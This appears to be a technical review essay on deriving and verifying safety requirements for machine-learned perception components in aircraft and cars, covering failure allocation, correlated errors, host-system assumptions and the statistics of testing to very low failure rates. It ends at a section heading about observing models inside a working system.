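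The derivation starts with how much harm a failure could cause. Pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves, so the warning is an extra safeguard for a distracted crew. Dmitriev and colleagues therefore classed "loss of alert", in which the warning fails without the crew knowing, as a failure of minor severity. US aviation guidance allows such a failure an average of once in 1,000 flight hours. They then divided this allowance among the parts of the system using a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the failures that could cause it. They allotted 4 in 10,000 per flight to missed signs. An average flight passes two signs, which halves the figure to 2 in 10,000. Pai calls this a limit per flight, but the halving makes sense only if the limit applies to each sign.

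Pai also corrects the name of the failure from "loss of alert" to "missing alert", because the alerting equipment is still working and available when the network overlooks a sign. The numbers stay the same, but the distinction matters in practice because a self-test can detect dead equipment but not an overlooked sign.

Giving software a probability of failure is unusual in aviation. Current guidelines set failure rates for hardware but require a rigorous development process for software, which always gives the same output for the same input. A trained network does too, but Pai argues that it can still have a probability of failure because images, including those it gets wrong, turn up with certain frequencies in use.

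The network must detect a sign from at most 85 metres away. At the top taxiing speed of 30 knots (15.4 m/s), the aircraft covers 46 metres during the three seconds the pilot needs to react, and another 20 metres while braking at 6 m/s². That leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. The system takes about ten images a second, so the network gets 12 in that time.

The post-processing software confirms a sign if the network has detected it in at least *k* of the 12 images, in any order. The component therefore misses the sign if the network misses it in at least 13 − *k* images. If *p* is the probability of a miss in one image, and the images fail independently of one another, the binomial formula gives the probability that the component misses the sign:

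P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(12 − i), summed from i = 13 − k to i = 12

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. Pai plots the result for several values of *k* and looks for combinations that keep it below 0.0002. The highest miss rate per image that meets this limit is about 0.177 if the rule requires five detections, 0.124 if it requires six, and about 0.087 if it requires seven. Pai chooses the six-detection rule and limits the network's miss rate on test images to 0.1, which leaves room for the network to do worse in use than in the test. With a network that misses the sign in exactly one image out of ten, the component would miss about one sign in 20,000, a quarter of what the objective permits.

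Dmitriev and colleagues had used the Poisson distribution instead and settled on five detections and a miss rate of up to 0.19. For that combination, the binomial formula gives 4 missed signs in 10,000, twice the limit. Pai's requirements also limit misses to 18.7% of any set of 12 images, or at most two, even though the component tolerates six misses. A network that missed 10% of images at random would exceed this limit in about 11% of sets.

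### The price of a lenient rule

The table below gives solutions to the same formula for other rules. These figures are not Pai's. The last column assumes that the network wrongly reports a sign in 5% of images that contain none, with these errors again independent of one another.

| Detections required out of 12 | Highest tolerable miss rate per image | Chance of a false alarm in 12 images without a sign |
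| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.49 | 46% |
| 2 | 0.38 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.30 | 2.0% |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.22% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.018% |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.0011% |
| 7 | 0.083 | 0.00005% |

The aircraft's objective is the same in every row, but the network may miss nearly half of all images in the first row and only 8% in the last. The host's objective alone therefore doesn't determine the model's target. Someone also has to choose the rule that combines twelve answers into one, and a rule that tolerates more misses produces more false alarms. These add up because no such sign is in view for most of the aircraft's time on the ground. A ten-minute taxi contains about 500 sets of 12 images, so even the six-detection rule would raise a false alarm in roughly one taxi out of 180.

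Pai leaves false alarms out of the calculation by assuming that nothing at the airport resembles a "No Entry" sign, and concedes that this makes the requirements more optimistic than they should be. The objective covers false warnings as well as missed signs, so a full derivation would have to divide the 2 in 10,000 between them, and both limits would be stricter.

### When errors come together

The binomial formula is valid only if a miss on one image doesn't make a miss on the next more likely. But twelve images taken within 1.2 seconds show the same sign from almost the same place. If the sign is faded or half covered with snow, the network may well miss it in all of them. In the extreme case, where the network misses the sign in either all twelve images or none, twelve images are no better than one. The tolerable miss rate is then 0.0002 whatever the rule, about 600 times lower than the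 0.124 from Pai's formula.

An average miss rate does not show which case applies. A network could miss only 0.1% of images, but if those misses were all of the same one sign in every 1,000, it would never detect that sign. Its average miss rate would be a hundredth of what Pai's requirement allows, yet it would overlook five times as many signs as the objective permits.

Real detectors make both independent and correlated errors. *CoDANN II*, a joint report by EASA, the European aviation regulator, and Daedalean, a company that develops neural networks for aircraft, describes how each kind arises. Sometimes a network fails because of a peculiarity of one image, and changing a single pixel would correct the error. The network is then no more likely to fail on the next image than on any other. At other times, the aircraft is somewhere that the training data covered poorly, or where the task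 is harder, and errors come in runs. For road vehicles, *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) calls the assumption of independence unrealistic for detectors that update often, because detections close together in time are highly correlated.

Pai admits that the images are correlated and that the condition for the formula fails. The paper offers two defences. The first is that the formula serves only to set the requirements, and that testers must check the finished component on real, correlated sequences. The second is that random errors lie between perfect behaviour and consistently wrong behaviour, so requirements based on them describe the worst tolerable case. The second defence fails for the per-image limit, as the network with the one invisible sign in 1,000 shows. The first is sound, but it makes the limit of 2 in 10,000 the standard for the component,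 because that is the limit testers have to check on real sequences. The miss rate of 0.1 is then a design target that helps the developer meet that standard.

Host systems often cannot tolerate long runs of errors. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches another that has stopped. Its tracking program retains objects between images and drops the stopped car only after nine misses in a row. Five more misses lead to a crash. If misses were independent and occurred 10% of the time, the probability of 14 in a row would be one in 100 trillion. That figure is unreliable because whatever hid the car in the first image is probably still hiding it in the fourteenth.

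One way to deal with this is to set a separate limit for each cause of error. *The missing link* (2021) does so for a component that locates oncoming cars. For each condition, it gives an expression that relates errors on single images to sequences of errors. It treats errors caused by rain as independent, so their probabilities multiply. Errors caused by the reflective surface of the oncoming car persist for as long as the car is in view, so multiplying their probabilities would be wrong. It is simpler to set one limit for the whole time window. One requirement in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* is that a detector must report a runway incursion within ten time steps with a probability above 99.99%. Testers can check this on recorded sequences without knowing how the errors within a sequence are related.

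### Dividing a car's risk by distance and by sensor

For a car, the importance of a missed object depends heavily on where the object is. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles*, start from a tolerable accident rate for the whole car of 0.68 per million hours, which comes from US accident statistics. For each kind of perception error, they multiply four probabilities:

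risk = P(error) × P(dangerous situation, given the error) × P(nobody can avert it) × P(harm, if nobody does)

The combined risk of all the errors must stay below the accident rate. Yu and colleagues assume that the planning and control software adds negligible risk, and their worked example covers only vehicles that perception misses. To estimate the second probability, they used recorded motorway traffic to simulate a following car that fails to perceive the vehicle ahead for one second, and counted how often it would crash at each distance. They in effect set the last two probabilities to 1, which is cautious. An optimisation program then chose a limit for each distance to keep the total risk within the target and the necessary test driving short.

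| Distance to the missed vehicle | Permitted misses per million hours |
| --- | --- |
| 0–25 m | 5.1 |
| 25–50 m | 5.9 |
| 50–75 m | 26 |
| 75–100 m | 82 |
| 100–125 m | 207 |
| 175–200 m | 1,560 |

The limit at long range is about 300 times looser than the one at close range. A single limit for all distances would be too strict far away or too lax nearby. For errors in position, Yu and colleagues base the limit on the severity of the crash instead of its probability. If an impact at up to 50 km/h is acceptable, a car at 130 km/h may misjudge the position of a vehicle ahead travelling at 80 km/h by up to 17 metres. They derive a tolerable error of about 10 km/h in the other vehicle's speed from the same impact speed.

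These limits apply to the car's perception as a whole, which in their example combines a camera with a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Each sensor has its own learned detector, and a tracking program merges the results. To divide the limit between the detectors, Yu and colleagues use the Shapley value from game theory. When players earn a sum together, a player's Shapley value is the average amount the sum grows when that player joins, over all the orders in which the players could join. Here the players are six properties of the detectors (the accuracy of the boxes, the miss rate and the false positive rate, for each sensor), and the sum is an error rate of the tracking program.

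Yu and colleagues replaced some of the detectors' errors with the correct answers, reran the tracking program, and fitted a linear model to the results. Misses by the lidar's detector affected the tracker's miss rate nearly eight times as strongly as misses by the camera's. They then searched for the least demanding set of improvements that would meet the limit for vehicles 25 to 50 metres away. This gave target miss rates of 9.67% for the camera and 3.49% for the lidar, along with targets for the other four properties.

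Those percentages don't meet the limit they were meant to satisfy. Putting all six targets back into the published linear model gives a miss rate of about 0.001, far above the limit of 0.00000587. In the final check, with data altered to match the targets, Yu and colleagues report that the tracker missed 0.000138 of all frames. They count this as a pass, although it is more than twenty times the limit. The units don't match either, because the limit is per hour and the result is per frame. At ten frames a second, the reported rate would mean about five missed frames an hour. The limits by distance don't depend on this step and are the more useful part of the work.

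Sharing a target between two sensors also raises the problem of simultaneous errors again, since dense fog can impair a camera and a lidar at once. ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic failures in cars, lets designers replace a strict requirement with two weaker ones on separate parts. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains that this is allowed only if the parts are sufficiently independent. Otherwise, each part keeps the original strict level. Yu and colleagues leave joint failures of the two detectors to future research.

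*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) gives a similar warning about emergency brakes. It splits the rate of unnecessary braking into the rate at which the system wrongly predicts a collision and the probability that such a prediction triggers the brakes. Wrong predictions can be far more frequent than unnecessary braking, so engineers can measure their rate sooner. However, the product of the two figures may be invalid if the analysis neglects dependencies between them.

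### Searching for the error a car can tolerate

In *Simulation Driven Design and Test for Safety of AI Based Autonomous Vehicles*, Singh, Hari and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA propose using simulation to find out how wrong a car's perception can be before the car does something dangerous, rather than starting from a probability. At each time step of a simulated drive, the simulator adds an error to the car's picture of its surroundings, for instance by shifting another vehicle two metres to the left. The planning software then reacts to the false picture. If the car comes within a set distance of any object, the run counts as unsafe. Many such runs trace the boundary of the errors that the car can tolerate, which Singh and colleagues call the safe contour.

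Each run contains a sequence of errors, so the method does not have to assume that errors are independent. But the number of possible sequences makes the search difficult. Ten seconds of driving at ten steps a second, with five other road users and two measurements for each, contain 1,000 quantities that could be wrong. Singh and colleagues suggest skipping impossible errors, such as a car in the sky, and ignoring road users too far away to hit. They also suggest running the search on a simple simulator that calculates only movement and gets through a ten-second scene in a few milliseconds.

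The resulting requirements would differ from scene to scene. Singh and colleagues expect a car on a motorway to need few misses and few false detections, whereas in a pedestrian zone it could tolerate false detections as long as it missed nobody. At a junction, it might need better perception of traffic from the side. They argue that a single requirement for all conditions wastes effort on some parts of the system and may leave others too weak for the situations that matter.

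However, this remains a proposal, because Singh and colleagues report no numerical results. They also warn that peculiarities of the simulator could distort the requirements. The contour separates tolerable errors from intolerable ones but doesn't specify how often a detector may cross it. A standard would also need that frequency, which would have to come from a risk target like Pai's or Yu's.

### From a lane departure to an accuracy score

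Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, follow the whole chain from the car to the model. Their example, from the University of York, is a car that keeps itself in the centre of a motorway lane at 31 m/s. A learned model finds the lane markings in the camera image, and a tracking program uses them to estimate how far the car is from the centre. The requirements at each level are as follows:

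- **Car:** it must stay within the safe part of the road, with a probability of failure below 1 in 100 million per hour.
- **Perception:** the error in the car's sideways position must not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames, with a probability of failure of 4.7 in a billion per hour. If the markings disappear, the software may extrapolate from earlier ones for at most 0.94 seconds.
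- **ML component:** separate requirements cover errors in the position of a marking, false detections, missed markings and long runs without a detection. Anything shorter than 30 centimetres doesn't count as a marking.
- **Model:** accuracy must be at least 0.889, recall (the share of real markings that the model finds) above 0.910, and precision (the share of reported markings that are real) above 0.995.

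Unlike Pai's per-image limit, the requirement on perception accounts from the start for the length of a run of errors. Shahbeigi and colleagues are also stricter about errors that recur whenever the same input appears, arguing that no probability can cover them and that developers must remove them. If testers find a failure they can reproduce, the earlier assumptions no longer hold and the safety analysis has to start again.

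The derivation is weakest at the step that sets the model's target. To allow for errors that persist from one frame to the next, Shahbeigi and colleagues use a growth model, which gives a minimum accuracy of 0.973. They then set the limit at 0.889 "in practice", citing test results and safeguards elsewhere in the car. This raises the permitted share of errors from 2.7% to 11.1%, and they offer no calculation for the difference. The limits on recall and precision are still based on the 2.7%. The 0.889 is a judgement, though a reader could mistake it for a number derived from the initial target of 1 in 100 million. It may be a reasonable judgement, but a standard would have to label it as one.

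The position requirement contains a smaller mistake. It limits the mean squared error to 0.66 metres, but squared error is measured in square metres, and 0.66 m² corresponds to a typical error of 0.81 metres. A model could meet that limit while its typical error exceeded what the perception requirement allows.

Shahbeigi and colleagues intend their scores to apply to one part of the operating domain, such as a motorway in sunshine. They would then add rain and other conditions one at a time, with requirements for each, until the parts cover the whole domain. The number of combinations grows quickly, as it does with the separate limits for the pedestrian detector. They try to limit this growth by leaving out conditions that don't affect the model, such as air temperature, and recording each omission.

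### Taking the target to another host

All these derivations produce a target that testers can check without the host system, but the right target may depend on that host. Yu and colleagues note that better planning software allows laxer requirements on perception. They tested three models of how a car should respond when another vehicle cuts in. The car crashed in three of 334 recorded situations with one model and in none with the other two, so the choice of model would change any limit derived from it. Bennaceur and colleagues also showed the host's influence when they made their simulated car brake gently at low confidence, which prevented most of the collisions with children without any change to the detector.

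Even official methods may neglect how the host system affects risk. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) examines ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise because a car's functions perform too poorly, even when nothing is broken. According to Yu and colleagues, one of the paper's objections is that the standard relies on probabilities that don't depend on the system. But a missed vehicle is less likely to lead to a crash if the car keeps a longer distance.

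The established engineering solution is to include the assumptions about the host in the standard. ISO 26262 calls a part developed this way a "safety element out of context". A supplier that doesn't yet know which car will use its component writes down what it assumes about the car, and develops the component to meet the requirements that follow from those assumptions. The carmaker must later check that the assumptions hold for its design. If one doesn't, either the car or the component has to change, or someone has to show that the difference is harmless.

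An assume-guarantee contract expresses the same idea in a form suited to formal analysis. The component guarantees a certain result if its surroundings satisfy certain assumptions. Pai cites earlier research that used such contracts for pedestrian detectors, with the required performance as the guarantee and conditions on the inputs as the assumptions. In Pai's view, this research did not explain how to arrive at the required numbers, which the aircraft derivation is meant to do.

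For the sign detector, the guarantee would be that it misses at most 2 signs in 10,000. The table lists the main assumptions behind this guarantee. The numerical effects in the last column are not in Pai's paper, but follow from its figures and the binomial formula.

| Assumption about the host | Value in the example | Effect of a different value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Braking | 6 m/s² | At 3 m/s², reacting and stopping take 86 m, more than the 85 m available, so no detector is good enough |
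| Taxiing speed | At most 30 knots | At 20 knots there is time for about 44 images. If half must be detections, a miss rate of 0.26 is tolerable |
| Signs per flight | 2 | With 10, the limit per sign falls to 0.4 in 10,000. The six-detection rule then tolerates a miss rate of 0.097, so a network at 0.1 fails |
| Role of the pilot | Looks for signs as well | If the crew relied on the warning, its failure would be more serious and the objective stricter |
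| Camera | Calibrated, with images arriving intact and in order | The miss rate from the test no longer applies |

Such a list lets the component have its own standard without implying that the standard suits every host. A manufacturer whose aircraft brake more gently can see before buying that the guarantee is of no use to it. The list also makes clear that the supplier is responsible for the miss rate and the manufacturer for the brakes.

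Under this arrangement, a supplier that wants to serve many hosts has to assume the most demanding one, so the component becomes better, and more expensive, than most hosts need. Singh and colleagues' complaint about requirements that ignore the situation applies here too. A standard could reduce this problem by defining several grades of component, each with its own assumptions about the host, so that a slow vehicle could use a lower grade than a fast one.

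Some assumptions emerge only during development. When Pai settles on six detections out of 12, for example, that choice also fixes how often the crew will hear a false warning, which nobody specified at the start. Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues (2022), in *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities*, recommend that developers record each such requirement and the reason for it, and send it back to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. This is routine when the host is known, but a supplier working out of context has nobody to send the requirement to and must add it to the list of assumptions for each later buyer to check.

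## How much testing shows that a model meets its target?

The aircraft's sign detector may miss at most 2 signs in 10,000, and Pai's *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* leaves testers to check this on real sequences of images. Detecting all of 1,000 test signs would not be enough to show that the detector meets this limit, because one that misses 2 signs in 1,000, ten times the limit, would still pass such a test about 13.5% of the time.

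### From no failures to an upper limit

Suppose the component misses each sign with probability *p*, and a miss on one sign doesn't make a miss on the next more likely. The probability that it gets through *n* signs without a miss is then (1 − p)^n. Testers look for the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

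The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. After *n* trials without a failure, testers can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Doctors call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who might conclude that there was no risk of a complication they had not yet seen. The same calculation works at other confidence levels, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* points out. For 99% confidence, the limit is 4.6/*n*.

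The 95% means that a component at or above the limit would pass the test at most one time in 20. A component that has passed isn't necessarily 95% likely to be good, because that probability also depends on how likely it was to be good before the test.

For a limit of 2 misses in 10,000 signs, testers need about 15,000 signs without a miss, or about 23,700 if they allow one miss. An average flight lasts four hours and passes two signs, so 15,000 signs would take 30,000 flight hours. If testers use recordings, each sign needs only 1.2 seconds of images and the whole test fits into five hours of video, but finding 15,000 different signs to film is difficult.

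The figure 3/n is an upper limit on the failure rate and a poor estimate of it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such cautious figures can distort later calculations. Suppose ten parts of a system each complete 15,000 trials without failing. Each part's limit is 2 failures in 10,000, and adding the ten limits gives 20 in 10,000 for the system. But the probability that none of the ten fails in its trials depends only on the sum of their failure rates, so the correct limit for that sum is still 2 in 10,000.

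### Why 35 images seem to be enough

The test looks much easier for single images. Under the rule that requires seven detections out of 12, the network may miss up to 8.3% of images. A test of 35 images without a miss, rather than 15,000 signs, is enough to show that it meets this limit.

Most of this saving comes from the binomial formula's assumption that errors are independent. The network that always misses one sign in every 1,000, but no others, would pass a test on 35 images of different signs about 97% of the time. On 15,000 different signs, it would miss about 15 and have less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing.

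Pai asks for far more than 35 images, but for another reason. Pai wants the miss rate in the test to lie within 1.2 percentage points of the true rate, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a larger error. Hoeffding's inequality, a bound that is valid whatever the distribution of the data, gives the number of images:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) = ln(2/0.001) / (2 × 0.012²) ≈ 26,393

Here ε is the tolerance and δ is the chance of exceeding it. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of images required. Pai notes that the bound is pessimistic and that a normal approximation would require fewer. For a network that misses 10% of images, the approximation gives about 6,800. Both methods require independent images, so 26,393 consecutive frames from one airport would not qualify.

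### Passing a bad model and failing a good one

Statisticians call the chance of passing a component that is too unreliable the consumer's risk, and the chance of failing one that is good enough the producer's risk. The rule of three controls only the consumer's risk. In each row of the table below, a component that misses exactly 2 signs in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing. The last two columns show how often better components fail the test.

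| Misses allowed | Signs needed | Failures if the true rate is 1 in 20,000 | Failures if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 15,000 | 53% | 78% |
| 1 | 23,700 | 33% | 69% |
| 2 | 31,500 | 21% | 61% |
| 5 | 52,600 | 5% | 43% |

A component four times better than the objective requires would fail the shortest test more than half the time. The supplier can reduce that risk by paying for a longer test or building a better component. The regulator can also reduce it by accepting a consumer's risk of 20% instead of 5%. About 8,000 signs without a miss are then enough, and the component that misses 1 in 20,000 fails 33% of the time, the same rate as in the test with 23,700 signs.

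Testers have to choose the plan before they start. Extending a test from 15,000 signs to 23,700 after seeing one miss raises the chance of passing a component at the limit from 5% to about 7.6%.

Testing each subgroup separately greatly increases the producer's risk. The criterion for the pedestrian detector limits the miss rate to 7% in each of 18 combinations of people, light and weather. The smallest possible test uses 42 pedestrians per subgroup and allows no misses. A detector with a true miss rate of 2% everywhere would pass in any one subgroup 43% of the time, but would practically never pass in all 18. With 200 pedestrians per subgroup and up to seven misses allowed in each, it would pass in all 18 about 40% of the time. With 300 pedestrians and up to 13 misses, this rises to 94%. A workable test therefore needs about 5,400 pedestrians in total, compared with 756 under the rule of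 three.

### Sampling conditions as they occur in use

These calculations are valid only if each kind of input appears as often in testing as it does in use. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) stress that a program's reliability is defined only for a given environment, and that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another.

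If the test set differs from real use only in its mix of conditions, testers can correct for this by weighting each condition's result by its expected share of use. For example, the detector misses 45% of pedestrians on rainy nights, when 10% of pedestrians appear, and 2% at other times. If only 20 of the 1,000 pedestrians in the test set appear on rainy nights, and the detector misses nine of those, its raw miss rate is 2.9%. Weighting the two miss rates by 10% and 90% gives the correct figure of 6.3%.

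Weighting corrects the average but also magnifies the uncertainty of a small sample. With nine misses out of 20, the true rate on rainy nights could be anywhere from 23% to 68%. Even if the 2% is exact, the weighted rate could then be between about 4.1% and 8.6%, which is too wide a range to show whether the detector meets a 7% limit. The remedy is to film many more rainy nights than a representative sample would contain and give each one less weight. With 180 misses out of 400, the range shrinks to between 5.8% and 6.8%. Weighting cannot help with a condition that is missing from the test set.

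### Counting independent trials

Images of the same sign are not separate trials, and neither are pictures of one pedestrian taken a tenth of a second apart. Statisticians call such a group a cluster. If each cluster contains *m* images, and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same cluster, then for estimating an average miss rate the *n* images are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

independent ones. For 12,000 images of 1,000 signs, that is 12,000 if ρ is 0, about 1,850 if it is 0.5, and 1,000 if it is 1.

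Clusters can also exist at a higher level. A tester might record 15,000 approaches to the same 50 signs. If the network either always or never detects a given sign, the approaches count as only 50 trials, and a test with no misses shows only that the miss rate is below 5.8%.

The simplest remedy is to count clusters instead of images, so that each sign contributes one pass or failure. This discards some information when errors within a cluster are loosely related. Mixed-effects models, which estimate how much results vary between and within clusters, keep more of it. Defence testers use them because trials on the same day tend to resemble each other, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation*. For a standard, the advantage of counting clusters is that an inspector can check the count, whereas the result of a mixed-effects model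 depends on how the analyst builds it.

### Errors in the labels

A few wrong labels can outnumber the failures that testers are looking for. If 1 in 1,000 labels marks a sign that isn't there, a test with 15,000 labeled signs will contain about 15 false misses, and even a perfect component will fail. If annotators overlook 1 sign in 1,000 and the component misses half of those, it misses at least 5 signs in 10,000, more than twice the limit, but those 5 won't appear in the test results.

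Developers have good reason to recheck every apparent failure, since it might be a labelling error, but nobody has the same incentive to recheck the apparent successes. If only the failures are corrected, the labelling errors that remain are those that make the component look better than it is. An audit should therefore check a random sample of labels, including those of inputs the component seems to have handled correctly, against a source other than the images, such as the airport's own map of signs.

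The rule of three applies to the audit too. To show that annotators overlook fewer than 1 sign in 10,000, the auditor would have to check about 30,000 signs and find that none were overlooked. For a strict target, it may be easier to compare the whole test set with the map.

### Updates and drift

A pass applies to only one set of trained weights, so every updated model needs a new test. Littlewood and Strigini point out that fixing a fault in a program can introduce a new one, although engineers often assume that a fix makes the program more reliable. They say that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the program for a long time without a failure. Retraining deserves at least as much caution, because it can change every weight in the network.

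A comparison with the old version can make retesting cheaper. The new version can miss a sign only if the old one missed it too or the two disagree, so

miss rate of new version ≤ miss rate of old version + rate of disagreement

Testers can measure disagreement on unlabeled recordings. However, showing that the disagreement rate is below 1 in 10,000 still takes about 30,000 signs with no disagreements, and extensive retraining usually causes some.

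Repeated tests on the same data make it more likely that a version passes by luck. If a developer submits 14 versions that are all exactly at the limit, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 51%. The developer may also learn from each failure what the test set contains. A standard should therefore require new or hidden test data for each version, or at least limit the number of attempts.

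Even an unchanged model can get worse if its inputs change. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that training tends to sacrifice accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones. Errors therefore increase when rare cases become common. One of its examples is a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital and then used at a hospital with very different patients. If the share of rainy nights rises from 10% to 20%, the pedestrian detector's average miss rate rises from 6.3% to 10.6%. Because of this risk, Pai limits the claim about the sign detector to the period in which its inputs are likely to remain stable.

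The operator can watch for such drift by tracking the conditions in which the component works, which requires no labelled images, and recalculating the weighted rate. To find out whether the miss rate within a condition has changed, someone has to label a sample. If the sample is 200 pedestrians a month and the alarm is set at eight misses, the operator would have a 97% chance of noticing a rise from 2% to 7% in the first month, and would get a false alarm in about one month out of 20 if the rate stayed at 2%. Sampling is impractical for the sign detector because each check would require thousands of labelled signs. Its operator has to rely mainly on monitoring the inputs, but software that looks for unfamiliar inputs is unreliable. The National Academies attribute this to networks learning only the features that the training task requires, so they may represent a new kind of object in the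 same way as a familiar one.

### Failures too rare for any test

Some targets are so strict that no practical test can confirm them. Critical systems on airliners must have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini argue that this isn't excessive, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft contains many such systems.

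Also in 1993, two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system that may fail in one of a billion ten-hour flights. Testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years for a single failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once. Butler and Finelli also considered two possible shortcuts:

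- **Extrapolation from earlier bugs.** Models of "reliability growth" predict how reliable a program becomes as engineers remove its faults. For one program, such a model predicted that they would have to remove 23 bugs, and that it would take about 340,000 years to find the last.
- **Redundancy.** Three teams write separate versions of a program, and the majority decides. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, that is about one system failure in 90 million hours. Without independence, the probability of failure could be as high as 1% per hour.

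Assuming independence makes the impossible test look possible here too, just as it reduces 15,000 signs to 35 images. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli cite, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independent versions would have. One reason, Littlewood and Strigini explain, is that some inputs are difficult for every version. Similarly, a faded sign that is difficult for one neural network is likely to be difficult for another.

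Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which combines test results with prior belief. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the chance that a system will run for a further time *t* after running for a time *t₀* without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is even, but the chance of another 10,000 is only 9%. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires a billion hours of testing without a failure. A strong prior belief could shorten the test, but that belief needs its own evidence. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, the same reasoning gives it an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding again, which is far too low to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

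Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to 1.3. This helps the sign detector, which encounters only two signs per flight, but not a car's perception software, which receives inputs continuously.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) acknowledge in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulator and the program that judges the results are correct. They also reject the fixed limits on what testing can show, such as 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses, that others had attributed to them. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can practically collect.

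Others drew opposite conclusions from the 1993 argument. Some engineers believe that nobody should attach probabilities to design faults. Others used the argument to defend aviation's practice of approving software because of how it was developed. Littlewood and Strigini reply that either side would still have to argue that its preferred practices make accidents rare enough, which is a claim about probability. Their reply is convincing, but it does not supply the missing evidence.

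More recent research tries to combine tests with other evidence without overstating either. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which analysts state only the prior beliefs they can defend, and the calculation takes the most pessimistic case consistent with them. It argues that operational testing is more important for machine learning because most established ways of checking a design don't work on a learned model. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) finds that the approach can provide enough confidence for less extreme failure rates, but that for extremely low ones the other evidence would have to justify very strong prior beliefs. Such beliefs deserve suspicion because expensive analyses that declare accidents extremely improbable often turn out to be wrong, as Strigini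 (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*.

Testing can verify some of the targets derived for cars and aircraft, but not all of them. The sign detector must be tested on 15,000 signs. Verifying Yu and colleagues' limit for vehicles missed within 25 metres, 5.1 per million hours, takes about 590,000 hours without a miss. A hundred cars driving day and night would take eight months, which is expensive but possible. The lane-keeping car's perception software may fail 4.7 times in a billion hours, and showing that by testing alone would take about 640 million hours, or 73,000 years.

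### Guidance from NIST

Current US guidance on the statistics of AI evaluation deals mainly with language models. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report, distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on one fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is its performance on the larger population of similar questions from which the set could have come.

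Suppose a model always answers 180 of a benchmark's 200 questions correctly and always gets the other 20 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 90%. Its generalized accuracy is also about 90%, give or take roughly four percentage points, because another 200 questions might have been easier or harder. Asking the same questions again would not reduce that margin. A standard meant to predict performance in use has to set its threshold for generalized accuracy, because otherwise a model could pass thanks to a lucky choice of questions.

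Keller and colleagues recommend that evaluators state which quantity they are estimating and what they assume, and demonstrate a type of mixed-effects model on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, this method often gives narrower confidence intervals than simple averages but requires more assumptions. It also separates inconsistency on the same question from differences between questions. On two sets of tasks, one about tables of penguins and one about logical fallacies, the language models averaged about 83%. They answered each penguin question more consistently than each fallacy question, but their scores varied more from one penguin question to another. An evaluator who wants a more precise generalized score should therefore add new questions to the penguin set, whereas repeated runs are more useful for the fallacy set.

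However, generalized accuracy refers to questions like those in the benchmark, which may not be the questions that users ask. The method accounts for clusters and sampling error, but a buyer still has to check whether the benchmark resembles the intended use. The summary also gives no pass mark or minimum confidence level.

NIST is addressing some of the other problems separately. In July 2026 it launched a programme that tests models on data their developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. This prevents test questions from leaking into the training data. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems*, a NIST report from March 2026, describes a growing need to monitor AI systems after release as well as evaluate them before it.

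## How can a model be observed and tested inside a working system?

A test on 15,000 signs requires access to the sign detector's input images and its outputs. A tester who has only the finished aircraft can see whether the warning comes on, but not what the detector reported. The methods below start with a tester who has only the finished aircraft and end with one who can replace the model.

### Watching the host

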